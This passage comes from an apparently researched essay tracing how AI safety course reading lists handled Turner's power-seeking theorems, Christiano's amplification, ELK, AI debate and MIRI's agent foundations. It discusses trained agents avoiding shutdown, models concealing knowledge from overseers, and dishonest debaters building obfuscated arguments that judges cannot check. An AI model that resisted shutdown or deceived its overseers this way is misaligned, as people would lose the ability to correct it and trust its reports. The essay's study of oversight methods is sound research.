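The more important part concerns what reward does. In the theorems, the reward function is the agent's goal. Turner argued in a July 2022 post, "Reward is not the optimization target", that this misdescribes reinforcement learning. During training, the reward usually determines how the algorithm adjusts the network, making behaviour that came before a high reward more likely and behaviour that came before a low one less likely. The finished system may never represent the reward, let alone have it as a goal.

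*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives a simple example of the difference. Other researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value collecting keys as well. When keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests, even though its reward was for chests throughout. Someone who knew only the reward function would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

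This breaks the inference people most want to draw from the theorems. Getting from "most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown" to "most trained systems will avoid shutdown" requires assuming that each reward function produces a system that pursues it. If training produces other goals, a count of reward functions is little evidence about the systems developers will get. A different argument would have to show what goals training produces and whether they favour avoiding shutdown.

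Turner's change of mind can be dated fairly closely. In September 2021, AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, interviewed him about the paper as a way to judge how likely stories of power-seeking AI are. His doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), still presented the theory in June 2022 and tried to extend it from optimal policies to learned ones. The general argument about reward followed a month later. He had rejected the usual reading of the theorems by 16 May 2023, when he added a note to the top of his explainer. In it he calls the post beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims and "practically irrelevant to alignment", and warns that it may damage readers' intuitions unless they have absorbed the argument about reward first.

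The May 2023 note is the better starting point for measuring removal lag. It has an exact date and concerns this particular work, whereas an organiser could have read the 2022 post without connecting it to the theorems.

In October 2024, Turner wrote that he fantasized about retracting the paper. He was proud of the mathematics, including the 281 theorems in his thesis. But he thought the papers showed a brash confusion that he considered typical of LessWrong around 2018, because they treated reward as the agent's goal without stating that assumption.

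Turner also reports that he has updated the 2021 paper with disclaimers on this point, and considers the revised version passable. But at least one copy of the preprint in circulation includes a warning that learned policies are rarely optimal and has no warning in its main text that a trained system may not pursue its reward. Its abstract contains neither warning. Researchers coding citations therefore can't assume that everyone who cites the paper has seen the disclaimers.

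### How much of the result survives

Turner had already co-written a stronger version by the time he added the note. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal. The result depends instead on whether a decision-making procedure is *retargetable*, meaning that changing some input, such as the goal, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

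The candy game shows why the agent doesn't have to be optimal. Suppose it picks the best ending only 60% of the time and each of the other two 20% of the time. If candy is best, it waits 40% of the time. If chocolate or the hug is best, it waits 80% of the time, so it is still more likely to wait than not in four of the six reward orders. The same reasoning applies to agents that settle for any outcome above some threshold, and to agents that think of a few plans at random and choose the best.

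This answers the simpler half of Turner's objection but only part of the other half, because the result still counts over goals, or whatever other input redirects the procedure. If the training process strongly favours some goals, the count no longer shows what is likely. Turner himself thinks that the sequel makes the mistake about reward less badly and has a chance of applying to realistic systems. He also considers it informative about the default incentives of agents that do care about outcomes, such as how many diamonds or paperclips exist. He rejects a particular way of getting from reward functions to predictions, but he hasn't abandoned instrumental convergence altogether.

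Other researchers think Turner takes the point about reward too far. In a later LessWrong discussion, one commenter argued that reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to increase reward, even if nobody can prove that they succeed. It seemed strange to the commenter to expect imperfect training to make a system safe but no less capable if perfect training would make it dangerous. The commenter also objected that Turner relied too much on chatbots trained with light human feedback, when developers had already begun to use reinforcement learning on models' reasoning.

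Another disagreement was about AlphaZero, a program that plays board games by searching through possible moves, guided by learned estimates of how good each position is. Turner argued that most of its optimising power does not come from searching on the reward itself, so the system may be pursuing something that had merely correlated with reward in the past. A critic answered that with enough search, AlphaZero would find the winning moves even where its estimates were wrong, and took this to mean that the whole system was pursuing the reward.

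Turner's slogan seems best read as a denial that reward automatically becomes the goal. The critics give good reasons to think that some systems, especially ones that plan, may come close to pursuing reward. But this claim is about a particular kind of system and training, and it needs its own evidence. The theorems can't provide it, because they assume the agent already has the goal.

### Thorstad's objections

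Thorstad's criticism would apply even if trained systems did pursue their rewards. He argues that the case for an AI catastrophe needs a much stronger claim than that power is useful for many goals. It has to show that agents would seek power, and enough of it that humanity would permanently lose control. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

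Thorstad first complains that the theorems support the wrong premise. They suggest that an agent will avoid shutdown, which would explain why a hostile system is hard to stop, but not why it would be hostile. Turner and colleagues only conjectured the step from keeping options open to seizing resources. Following the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, he adds that disempowering humans might close off options, since it would leave an AI with fewer other agents to interact with. An agent could also want POWER, in the paper's sense, for a benign purpose such as saving the whales.

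This is a fair criticism of anyone who cites the theorems as evidence that AI will try to take over, but a much weaker one of someone who cites them only to argue that an agent with the wrong goal may resist being switched off.

In his second objection, Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour entering it. Either developers can make an AI safe by building it a Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that its states are much the same and ignore how many there are. But if the number of states doesn't matter in Dreamland, it's hard to see why it should matter that shutdown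 is only one state.

The candy game has the same weakness. If the candy comes in four flavours and each flavour counts as a separate ending, four of the six endings involve candy, so two thirds of reward functions favour taking it immediately. The only change is that the modeller has described the candy in more detail. The theorem is true of both versions, because it only describes what follows from a given list of states. But anyone who uses it to make a forecast needs a reason to think that the list matches the distinctions in a real system's goals. This looks like the most serious of Thorstad's objections, and better training theory alone would not remove it.

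His third objection is to treating shuffled values as likely ones. Suppose somebody values helping an old woman across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers produces a robber, but this doesn't show that the person could easily have become one. Similarly, even if most shuffled versions of an AI's values would lead it to avoid shutdown, this doesn't show that the AI was likely to end up with one of them, because developers choose rewards and training data for a reason.

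Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and a footnote allows that some shuffled versions may be more likely than others in practice. They replied that it may still be hard to find a reward function that does not encourage bad power-seeking. That may well be true, but the support for it comes from experience with reward functions that went wrong, and the theorems add little to that support.

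### What readers still find

Ngo's 2022 curriculum lists the paper as an optional reading for the week on goals and misalignment. Ngo describes it as "proving that many agents converge to power-seeking", which goes further than the paper does. The theorems cover how many reward functions make certain actions optimal, not which agents people will build.

Still, this entry isn't persistence under the definition used here, because the curriculum predates Turner's May 2023 note. It does seem to be later than his post on reward, since another optional reading for the same week is a paper from October 2022. The rest of that week contains most of what a careful reader would need. The introduction separates the reward function from the goals a system learns, the core readings include the research on keys and chests, and a note explains that a trained policy does not consult its reward function while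 it carries out a task. But no sentence connects any of this to the theorems.

Alignment 201, the more advanced course, comes closer. The optional resources for its first unit, BlueDot Impact's *Further Understanding the Alignment Problem*, include "Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power" directly above "Reward is not the optimization target". Someone who reads both will learn what Turner came to think about reward, so this just about counts as a flagged mention. But the list gives only titles, so a participant short of time could easily read the first and skip the second. Turner asks in his note that people who will read only one of his alignment posts read the one about reward.

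Calculating a removal lag would require editions from after May 2023 that list their optional readings, but most of the later outlines in the sample do not list them.

A warning about the theorems can start with a reader's objection, as in a 2023 exchange on LessWrong. The reader objected to how an article for AI Safety Info, a website that answers newcomers' questions about AI risk, presented the theorems. The reader said they don't show that any given agent will probably seek power, only that most agents in a collection formed by shuffling their goals will.

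The article's author agreed about Turner's own work. But the reader also saw some support for the stronger claim, that individual trained agents will probably seek power, in a later paper by the DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna and a colleague, which the author had also listed. The paper is about what a trained agent does in situations it did not meet in training. The author called it a nice improvement because it doesn't choose reward functions at random. The reader replied that the result still seemed to depend on the ratio of shutdown states to other states, and drew on Turner's comments to argue that the counting argument would fail if training favoured some goals over others.

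By the end they agreed on most points apart from terminology. The author invited the reader to comment on the draft, and the reader promised to try to add a short caveat. This was much faster than a published paper would allow, but it depended on one reader who understood the problem, had time for a long technical discussion and was willing to write the correction for free.

Other reference sites also cite the paper. Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results* lists six of the wiki's own pages that cite the paper, including those on instrumental convergence, power-seeking AI and corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to let people correct it). The list shows how much the wiki uses the paper, but not whether any of those pages mention that Turner changed his mind.

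Academic papers still cite the theorems too. Three from 2025 and 2026 use them in very different ways, but three papers are far too few to estimate how many citations are favourable or whether yearly citations have fallen since 2023.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) relies on the power-seeking theorems. It presents power-seeking as something researchers have proved or measured in restricted settings, including optimal policies. It states that it claims no more than this, that nobody knows whether today's most advanced systems treat shutdown as a loss, and that Turner has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. A coder should count this as a favourable citation with a flag. The paper shows that an author can use the theorems after Turner's change of mind without misleading readers.

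*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is harder to classify. It groups the theorems with similar results and notes that they make substantial assumptions about the situations an agent faces. It still finds something importantly right in the idea that power is a convergent goal, and gives a separate formal argument for it. It concludes that in many situations the idea does not help predict what an agent will do, because none of the agent's options clearly gives it more power than the others, but that the idea is more useful if agents have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. The citation is best coded as descriptive, because the paper defends instrumental convergence without relying on Turner's proof. Counting every defence of the general idea as support for the theorems would make them look more persistent than they are.

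Thorstad's 2026 paper is critical of the theorems, yet its reference list includes neither "Reward is not the optimization target" nor Turner's note. In an earlier version, from 2024, Thorstad made a related point, warning against confusing what training rewards with what a system learns to optimise internally. A philosopher who learns about the theorems from the 2026 paper will find strong reasons to doubt them, but won't learn that Turner, their first author, has doubts of his own.

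## Iterated amplification and eliciting latent knowledge in course readings

Christiano never renounced iterated amplification, the training scheme he had been developing since about 2016. He turned to a different problem in 2021, and courses kept assigning the older work. Turner's explainer has a note at the top for readers, but a newcomer to amplification has to look at what its main supporters did next to learn what became of it.

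Amplification is meant to address a limit of human feedback. Developers often train a model by asking people which of its answers are better, which only works if people can tell. The slides in the Future of Life Institute's *Iterated Amplification and Debate* (2019) describe the worry that once AI passes human level, its behaviour may be too complex for people to judge. People would then reward answers that merely look right.

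### How amplification works

The process starts with a model that answers easy questions about as well as a person could in a few minutes. Someone takes a harder question, splits it into easy ones, gives each to a copy of the model and combines the answers. This is the amplification step, because the person and the copies can do more together than either could alone. Developers then train a new model to produce the combined answer in one go, a step known as distillation. The person moves on to harder questions with copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats:

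new model ≈ person + copies of the previous model

BlueDot Impact's early 2024 introduction to iterated amplification uses book summaries as its example. Nobody can check a summary of a long novel directly without reading the novel, but a person can check a summary of one page, then a chapter summary against the page summaries, then the book summary against the chapter summaries. For distillation, the developers use the whole book and the finished summary as a single training example.

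The effort behind each answer grows quickly. Suppose every question splits into ten and the first model imitates one person working alone. The next model imitates a person with ten such helpers, so its answer represents 11 small pieces of human work. Another round brings that to 111, and another to 1,111, though no person ever handles more than one question and ten answers. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, improved in a similar way. It searched for better moves than its network would have picked without searching, and DeepMind then trained the network on the results.

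Christiano called the ideal limit of this process HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH". HCH's answer to a question is whatever a person would say if they could ask HCH as many smaller questions as they liked. Each of those questions is answered by another person who can do the same, and so on without end. Nobody could build this, but it is defined clearly enough for critics to argue about. If HCH would give bad or dangerous answers, a perfect version of amplification would too. In 2022, Ngo set an exercise asking participants why an ideal implementation of HCH might not be aligned. One possible answer is that each person sees only part of the problem, so together they could reach a conclusion that none of them would accept if they saw all the reasoning.

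Real models would also make mistakes. If each of the 111 steps is right 99% of the time, and one error anywhere spoils the answer, the final answer is right only about a third of the time. People could reduce errors by asking the same question in several ways and comparing the answers, but somebody has to show that these checks remove errors faster than the extra steps add them.

In their 2018 paper, Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested the scheme on small algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The model learned to solve them without seeing the correct answers to the full problems. But a short program split the problems in place of a person, and the researchers already knew how to split them. The experiment shows that the training loop can work if the splitting works, but it leaves open whether people can split the questions they care about.

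### Whether people can split hard questions

The *factored cognition* hypothesis is that a group can solve a problem together even if each member sees only a fragment of it. Ought, a research non-profit, tested this on people instead of models, because if people can't solve a problem this way, there is little reason to expect copies of a model to do so.

In an experiment Ought reported in January 2020, participants judged arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, but not the review or the other steps. The method caught some false claims because the arguments for them contained a step that looked implausible even in isolation. But participants often disagreed about which steps were valid. Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of only a few steps, though it expected better instructions and larger trees of questions to improve the results.

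OpenAI had more success in 2021, when it applied the page-by-page method to whole novels with a version of GPT-3. Reynolds (2023), in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, notes that the model achieved the best results to date on a standard test of book summaries, and that people could evaluate its work quickly without reading the books. Books are a convenient case, though, because they are already divided. Even so, a remark on page 10 may matter only because of what happens on page 300, and whoever summarises page 10 cannot know that.

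Splitting problems also makes models more capable, regardless of its effect on safety. Least-to-most prompting, a method from 2022, has a model break a problem into smaller ones and solve them in order. Reynolds reports that it raised GPT-3's accuracy from 16.2% with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 99.7% on a test of turning short commands into sequences of actions. But the model splits the problem itself, and the method doesn't require anyone to be able to check the pieces.

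Factored cognition seems to work for some tasks, but nobody has shown how far it extends. This is disappointing for a hypothesis meant to cover nearly everything, though it doesn't refute the hypothesis.

### Why Christiano and Ought moved on

Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit for theoretical work on alignment. In December 2021, ARC published a long report on *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), its name for the problem of getting a model to report the information it has when people can't check the answers.

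The report's main example is a vault with a diamond inside. An AI system operates the vault's defences and predicts what the cameras will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the system's prediction of the camera image looks fine, even though the system may have represented the theft internally. The developers could train a second component, a *reporter*, to read the system's internal state and answer "Is the diamond still there?", using cases where people know the answer.

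But two different reporters would pass this training, one that answers from the model's latent knowledge and one that answers with what a person watching the cameras would believe. They give the same answers whenever the person is right, as in all the training cases. They differ only when the thief fools the camera, which is when an honest answer matters most. ELK is the problem of training a reporter of the first kind rather than the second.

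With amplification, people with enough AI assistants could investigate the vault more thoroughly and catch more thieves. ARC ruled this out as a complete solution because ordinary training might discover facts about the world faster than any process that people can follow step by step. The model would then still have information that the people and their assistants lacked. ARC wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so one plausible way for amplification to fail was enough to reject it. Someone who only wants to improve the supervision of real models has much less reason to give up on it.

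By late 2022, ARC's theorists had changed direction again and were trying to formalise what counts as an explanation of a network's behaviour, short of a strict proof. In a follow-up on ELK that November, Christiano suggested using such explanations to detect anomalies. Normally the cameras show a diamond because there is one. If the model predicts the same image for a different reason, the method can raise an alarm even though nobody has translated the model's knowledge into words. ARC was therefore still working on ELK, but with a new approach.

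Ought's withdrawal looks more like a change of business. It built Elicit, a research assistant that finds and summarises academic papers, and Elicit became a separate company in 2023. But Ought's leaders had argued in 2022 that developers should supervise each step of an AI system's reasoning, not only its final results. That approach relies on breaking tasks into steps that people can understand, an idea that continued after the experiments ended.

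Course materials made these departures sound more like a failure. BlueDot's 2024 introduction first says that there was little ongoing safety research on direct task decomposition because breaking every problem into simple subtasks is very hard. It later says more bluntly that researchers "abandoned" the approach because factored cognition does not seem to hold for all tasks. In a footnote, the team says it is fairly confident but not certain about the lack of research, and asks readers to get in touch if they know of any. The point about factored cognition is reasonable, but it is BlueDot's explanation, not Christiano's. His reason was that a model might know things that no amount of assisted human inquiry would uncover. That problem would remain even if every question could be split perfectly.

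December 2021 is the best date for Christiano's withdrawal from amplification when measuring persistence, because ARC's report made his new priority public then. The report does not announce that he had dropped amplification. A course that still assigned his 2018 paper in 2022 had not overlooked a retraction, since he had set the framework aside for something he considered more fundamental.

### The obfuscated arguments problem

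Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, also depends on splitting questions. One AI system breaks its case into smaller claims, the other picks the claim it thinks is false, and they continue until they reach a claim simple enough for the human judge to check. The judge looks at only one branch of the argument, which can be enough because, as Ngo notes, a debater is supposed to lose for making a single incorrect statement. An honest debater therefore needs to find only one false claim in a dishonest argument.

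Barnes and Christiano reported in December 2020 that this can fail. In experiments with human debaters, dishonest players built long arguments in which the honest player could tell that something was wrong but not where.

Suppose the dishonest debater divides its case into 100 claims, one of which is false, and all of which are too hard for either debater to check. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong, so it knows that at least one claim is false. But if it can only pick a claim at random, it has a 1% chance of picking the false one. The judge can't accept "there's a mistake somewhere" as a winning reply, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. That leaves the judge with all 100 claims to check, and many more in a deeper argument.

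The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. It can turn a question that is easy to answer directly into a collection of hard ones. The problem therefore extends beyond debate, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes it as a significant vulnerability in many recursive approaches. An amplification scheme would also be exposed if the model, rather than the person, chose how to split the question and gained something from a particular answer.

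Christiano helped write the original proposal, so this is a case of him narrowing his own claim in light of experiments. It is also the clearest negative result in the group, because Ought's findings were mixed and ARC's objection to amplification was an argument about what might happen.

### From core reading to summary

More reading lists are available for these ideas than for the power-seeking theorems, because several course pages cover supervising advanced AI, usually as *scalable oversight*. An undated list from about 2021, *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, adapts an early version of the Cambridge syllabus. Its required texts include Christiano's post on HCH (an unreachable ideal of amplification) and OpenAI's post on debate. The paper with experiments on the only version of amplification anyone had tried is optional.

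By late 2021, the main course's core readings included the amplification paper, Ought's account of factored cognition, and a reading on debate, but not Barnes and Christiano's post warning about a problem with debate. Ngo made the post a core reading in 2022, two years after it appeared. The course continued to teach debate, but it now asked every participant to read the warning too.

In the next edition, early in 2023, BlueDot Impact spread the subject over two weeks. It kept the debate proposal as a core reading but made the negative result optional. *Unit 5* lists that result among nine further readings, which also include "Two-turn debate doesn't help humans answer hard reasoning comprehension questions".

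BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4*, from an edition no earlier than 2024, still has the amplification paper as a core reading, but now places it after BlueDot's own introduction. Before spending an hour on the paper, participants therefore learned that researchers had abandoned the approach. The introduction partly counts as a flag, although it gives BlueDot's impression of the field, not Christiano's later view or the result of a particular experiment. If it counts, the removal lag for amplification is a little over two years.

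The same unit treats debate less carefully. Barnes and Christiano's post is absent even from the optional readings. The introduction mentions that obfuscated arguments may be hard to refute, but its example is tobacco companies that used marketing to persuade people that smoking was harmless, which exploited people's biases. The problem Barnes and Christiano describe would remain even if the judge were perfectly rational, because neither the judge nor the honest debater can find the flaw. A participant could easily conclude that better judges would solve the problem.

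BlueDot gave participants a chance to work this out for themselves. In its session plan for March 2024, they spend half an hour suggesting improvements to debate and asking why their ideas might fail. They then teach each other about another approach, including why it might not work. But they can only discuss objections that at least one of them has read or thought of.

Since then, the original texts have mostly stopped being core readings. *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* no longer includes the amplification paper but keeps HCH as an optional reading, with a note describing it as a way to think about the ultimate goal of amplification schemes. MAIA's *Week 5*, apparently for the group's summer 2026 course, has BlueDot's introduction as its only core reading on scalable oversight. It lists HCH and the obfuscated arguments post as recommended readings and puts the amplification and debate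 papers in a lower tier.

*Unit 2* of BlueDot Impact's current technical course also assigns the introduction. It includes a short explanation of debate and some experimental papers as optional readings, but none of the older texts on amplification. *Unit 3* of BlueDot's fast-track course likewise assigns the introduction and makes the debate paper optional.

A dash in the table means the text is not on the reading list, or not in the oversight unit if only that unit is available.

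| List | Amplification paper | HCH | Debate proposal | Obfuscated arguments | ELK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, about 2021 | Optional | Core | Core | – | – |
| Ngo, late 2022 | Core | Optional | Core | Core | Optional |
| BlueDot Impact and Reynolds, early 2023 | Core | Optional | Core | Optional | Optional |
| BlueDot Impact, 2024 or later | Core | – | Core | – | – |
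| *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* | – | Optional | Core | Optional | Follow-up only, optional |
| MAIA, 2026 | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | – |
| BlueDot Impact, current course | – | – | – | – | – |

Nearly all these lists descend from the Cambridge syllabus or rely on BlueDot's introduction, so the table mainly shows how one family of courses changed. Unlike agent foundations, the subject stayed in the courses, but the organisers replaced most of the original texts with a summary.

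Course descriptions changed faster than the research did. In late 2022, a year after Christiano had turned to ELK, Ngo introduced decomposition as part of the most prominent research directions in technical AGI safety. The second week of Alignment 201 was on the same topic. About fifteen months later, BlueDot told participants that researchers had abandoned it. Neither description was quite accurate at the time, and someone who took the course in 2022 would have had a very different idea of where the field stood from someone who took it in 2024.

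ELK was never a core reading in any of these lists, even in the year after ARC published it. Ngo filed it under interpretability, as a possible long-term goal for that field, and in early 2023 it was an optional reading for people with a strong machine learning background. The reason was its length. Ngo allowed 60 minutes for the first 38 pages alone, while the five core readings on decomposition took 110 minutes together. As a result, participants spent their time on Christiano's work from before 2021, and few of them would have learned what he was doing instead, which the course could have explained in a single sentence beside the amplification paper.

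### Whether these ideas deserved to stay

Course organisers were right to keep debate in their readings. If they had dropped it after the obfuscated arguments result, newcomers would have missed an active line of research that has since produced a partial answer to the problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which Irving co-wrote, changes the two debaters' tasks. The prover, Alice, breaks a question into smaller claims as before. The estimator, Bob, now gives each claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then choose a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

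In the earlier example, Bob can give each of the 100 claims a 99% chance of being true, which is right if exactly one is false and nobody can tell which. But the chance that 100 independent claims are all true is then only about 37%, which weakens Alice's conclusion. To defend it, she has to show that Bob underrated a particular claim, and she can't, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either. So she can't win under the new rules, even though not knowing where the flaw was didn't hurt her under the old ones.

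The mathematical guarantee requires stability, which roughly means that a correct answer has a supporting argument that small errors in Bob's probabilities won't overturn. A chain of 100 claims is unlikely to be stable. If Bob had given each claim 99.9% instead of 99%, the chance that all of them are true would rise from 37% to about 90%. So Alice might have a sound argument of this kind and still fail to establish it. The paper requires stability only for the method to be useful, not for it to be safe, because an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover's incorrect argument without it. The method might therefore reject some true answers but shouldn't accept false ones.

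The theorem is real progress, but it assumes that the debaters play well. It doesn't show that training will produce such debaters, or that enough of the questions people care about have stable arguments.

Some experiments with existing models have been encouraging. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help, and weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. The test favoured debate because the debaters could quote passages that the judge could trust. Another study that year found that the benefit over answering directly depended on the task, and was clearest when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. These results are more encouraging than the 2022 finding that a short debate did not help people with reading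 comprehension, but neither study deals with the long, unsearchable arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debater can follow the rules, say only true things and still reveal information that it shouldn't, such as a private detail that supports a correct answer but that the judge had no need to see. Success at debate would at best secure honesty, which is a narrower goal than safety. The paper also notes that researchers have begun to build debate-based safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use, and that these require further assumptions about training and deployment.

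The case for keeping amplification is weaker. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues use "amplified oversight" as another name for scalable oversight, and treat it as a way to help people evaluate AI as tasks get harder. Christiano started with the same aim, but the name now covers a family of techniques, so its survival is poor evidence that anyone has revived his cycle of amplification and distillation. A short account of the cycle seems about right for an introductory course today, because it explains where debate and related techniques came from, but requiring every participant to read the 2018 paper is hard to justify.

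The reading lists are now slow to add newer work on debate. MAIA recommends the obfuscated arguments post to its 2026 participants, but neither its week on oversight nor BlueDot's current unit includes the 2025 paper that responds to it. Both courses assign the same introduction, which describes the field as of early 2024, more than a year before that paper came out. A participant who follows MAIA's recommendations will learn about the problem debate ran into in 2020, and could reasonably assume that nobody has found a way around it.

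## MIRI's agent foundations research and its removal from courses

BlueDot cut agent foundations from a whole unit to two paragraphs in the same year that MIRI closed the team behind the research. The dates and what BlueDot told its participants both suggest that the course was not following MIRI.

### Agents that are part of their world

Most theories of decision-making treat an agent like someone playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can change the player. In principle, the player could also memorise the whole game. The Markov decision processes behind the power-seeking theorems work this way, because the agent is not part of any state.

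A robot doesn't have this separation. Its computer sits in the building it is reasoning about, and somebody could unplug it or rewrite its software. A course participant's notes, *Week 7*, describe the main difficulties. The agent must be smaller than its environment, so it can't store a full model of that environment. It also can't write down everything its actions will do, because those actions change the agent too. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI wrote about this problem in 2018, calling it *embedded agency*.

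Demski's main research programme is about when an AI system that can modify itself would keep its safety-relevant properties. The system can copy these properties easily, but it also has to trust a successor at least as intelligent as itself, which is hard because it can't predict in detail what the successor will do. It therefore needs some general reason for trust, such as an understanding of the successor's goals. People face the same problem when they decide whether to trust an advanced AI.

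MIRI wanted to understand agency well enough to reason about such cases in advance. (This was separate from Yudkowsky's earlier proposal about what a powerful AI should ultimately aim for.)

### Logical induction

The best-known result from this research is about a limit of ordinary probability theory, which assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs. For example, the definition of pi determines whether some extremely distant decimal digit is a 7, so the theory allows only a probability of 0 or 1. But someone who can't compute the digit and has to bet would sensibly say 1/10. An embedded agent is often in this position because it has to guess the results of calculations too long for it to run, including those of other AI systems.

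In 2016, Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a standard for such guesses. They imagined a market in mathematical statements, where a share pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true and nothing if it is false. The price of a share is the reasoner's probability for the statement. The traders are computer programs, each with a limit on how long it can take to work out its trades. The reasoner meets the standard if no such program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

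Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at 20 cents for one distant digit after another, although only a tenth of the digits turn out to be 7s. A simple program could sell one share in each statement:

average profit per share = price − average payout = $0.20 − $0.10 = $0.10

After 1,000 digits it would have made about $100, and its profits would keep growing. It can limit its losses by starting with tiny stakes and betting more only as it wins. A reasoner that meets the standard therefore can't keep making this mistake, and its prices must move towards 10 cents. If another program finds a quick way to calculate some of the digits, it can make money on those digits until the prices reflect the calculations too.

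Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this standard. Their algorithm simulates a growing number of traders and sets prices at which the traders' combined trades make almost no profit, whichever unsettled statements turn out to be true. Its probabilities become consistent with one another in the long run, and it can learn a pattern well before anyone proves it.

The algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantee doesn't cover how good its probabilities will be by any given time. The result gives a precise meaning to reasoning well with limited computing power, but it doesn't show how to build a safe system or check whether a language model reasons this way. Whether that counts as progress on alignment depends largely on how much time one thinks remains to connect the theory to real systems.

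### What MIRI stopped doing

MIRI made agent foundations its main research focus in 2013. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to new research directions that involved more engineering, and it kept most of that work private. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, hoped to find a basis for AI that didn't rely on gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that developers use to train nearly all modern systems.

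In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. He didn't know whether it had failed because of how they carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. They also thought they were moving too slowly for the time available.

MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the institute was "scaling back" these directions. At least one forum user misread this as including agent foundations, and a MIRI employee replied that the older work was continuing. The strategy update listed that work separately and named two examples as MIRI's most interesting public research of the year: Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which don't start from a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa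 Kosoy and Alex Appel of how to reason when none of one's hypotheses is exactly right.

MIRI's December 2020 statement announced a withdrawal from research other than agent foundations. Over the next two years, MIRI kept the agent foundations team the same size and did not try to expand it.

MIRI (2024) then announced on 4 January that it would probably put policy and communications ahead of all its research. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained that MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find technical solutions in time, and that the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. Yudkowsky and Soares went further and held that people should not attempt technical alignment until they had found ways to make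 themselves more intelligent.

MIRI's Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a footnote to the announcement. She argued that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that its experience with agent foundations could help it produce theoretical frameworks useful to regulators.

In January, MIRI still planned to continue its alignment research, and its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated that MIRI supported various technical programmes. Nine weeks later, its *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), dated 14 June, announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. MIRI had considered changing the team's focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, but decided against both.

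One reader wanted a post-mortem on the research. Another asked why an institute that hoped to halt AI development wouldn't pay for the work people were supposed to do during the halt. A MIRI employee answered that leadership didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the employee still considered its existence a net good.

### From a shared week to a short note

Agent foundations never had a very secure place in the main course on AI alignment. *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* advertised an edition for January to March 2022, whose outline listed only governance for week 7. The participant's notes list both agent foundations and governance for that week, so they probably come from a later edition in 2022.

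Agent foundations now has a whole unit in BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)*, where it is unit 8 and governance is unit 7, but participants could almost certainly skip it. Reynolds, who summarised the course for the first cohort of that year, lists governance as the default for week 7 and agent foundations as the alternative. He puts the alternative at about 100 minutes of reading, which matches the time on BlueDot's page for unit 8.

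BlueDot listed seven texts as required for the unit, but for this reason a researcher should not code any of them as core. The same applies to Alignment 201, where BlueDot made agent foundations the second track of unit 7, with four required texts and nearly three hours of reading. A researcher who used only the unit pages would count 11 core listings instead of zero.

The 2023 unit also covered more than MIRI's programme. It began with AIXI, an idealised mathematical model of an agent that stands outside its environment, and included MIRI's work on embedded agents, logical decision theory and logical induction. The other three required texts, on causal diagrams, side effects and conflict between AI systems, were by researchers outside MIRI.

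BlueDot Impact's June 2024 course no longer included the unit. It ended with a page on areas the course had not covered, with two paragraphs on agent foundations and three on shard theory. BlueDot described agent foundations as "in some ways" the basic science of alignment and did not mention MIRI. The October 2024 course repeated the two paragraphs word for word, although MIRI had closed its agent foundations team more than three months earlier.

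BlueDot's later technical course doesn't seem to have brought agent foundations back. One participant's account, *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, describes topics that include training safer models, interpretability and reducing harm. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) describes a similar range for that spring's course and doesn't mention agent foundations either.

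### The removal lag depends on the starting date

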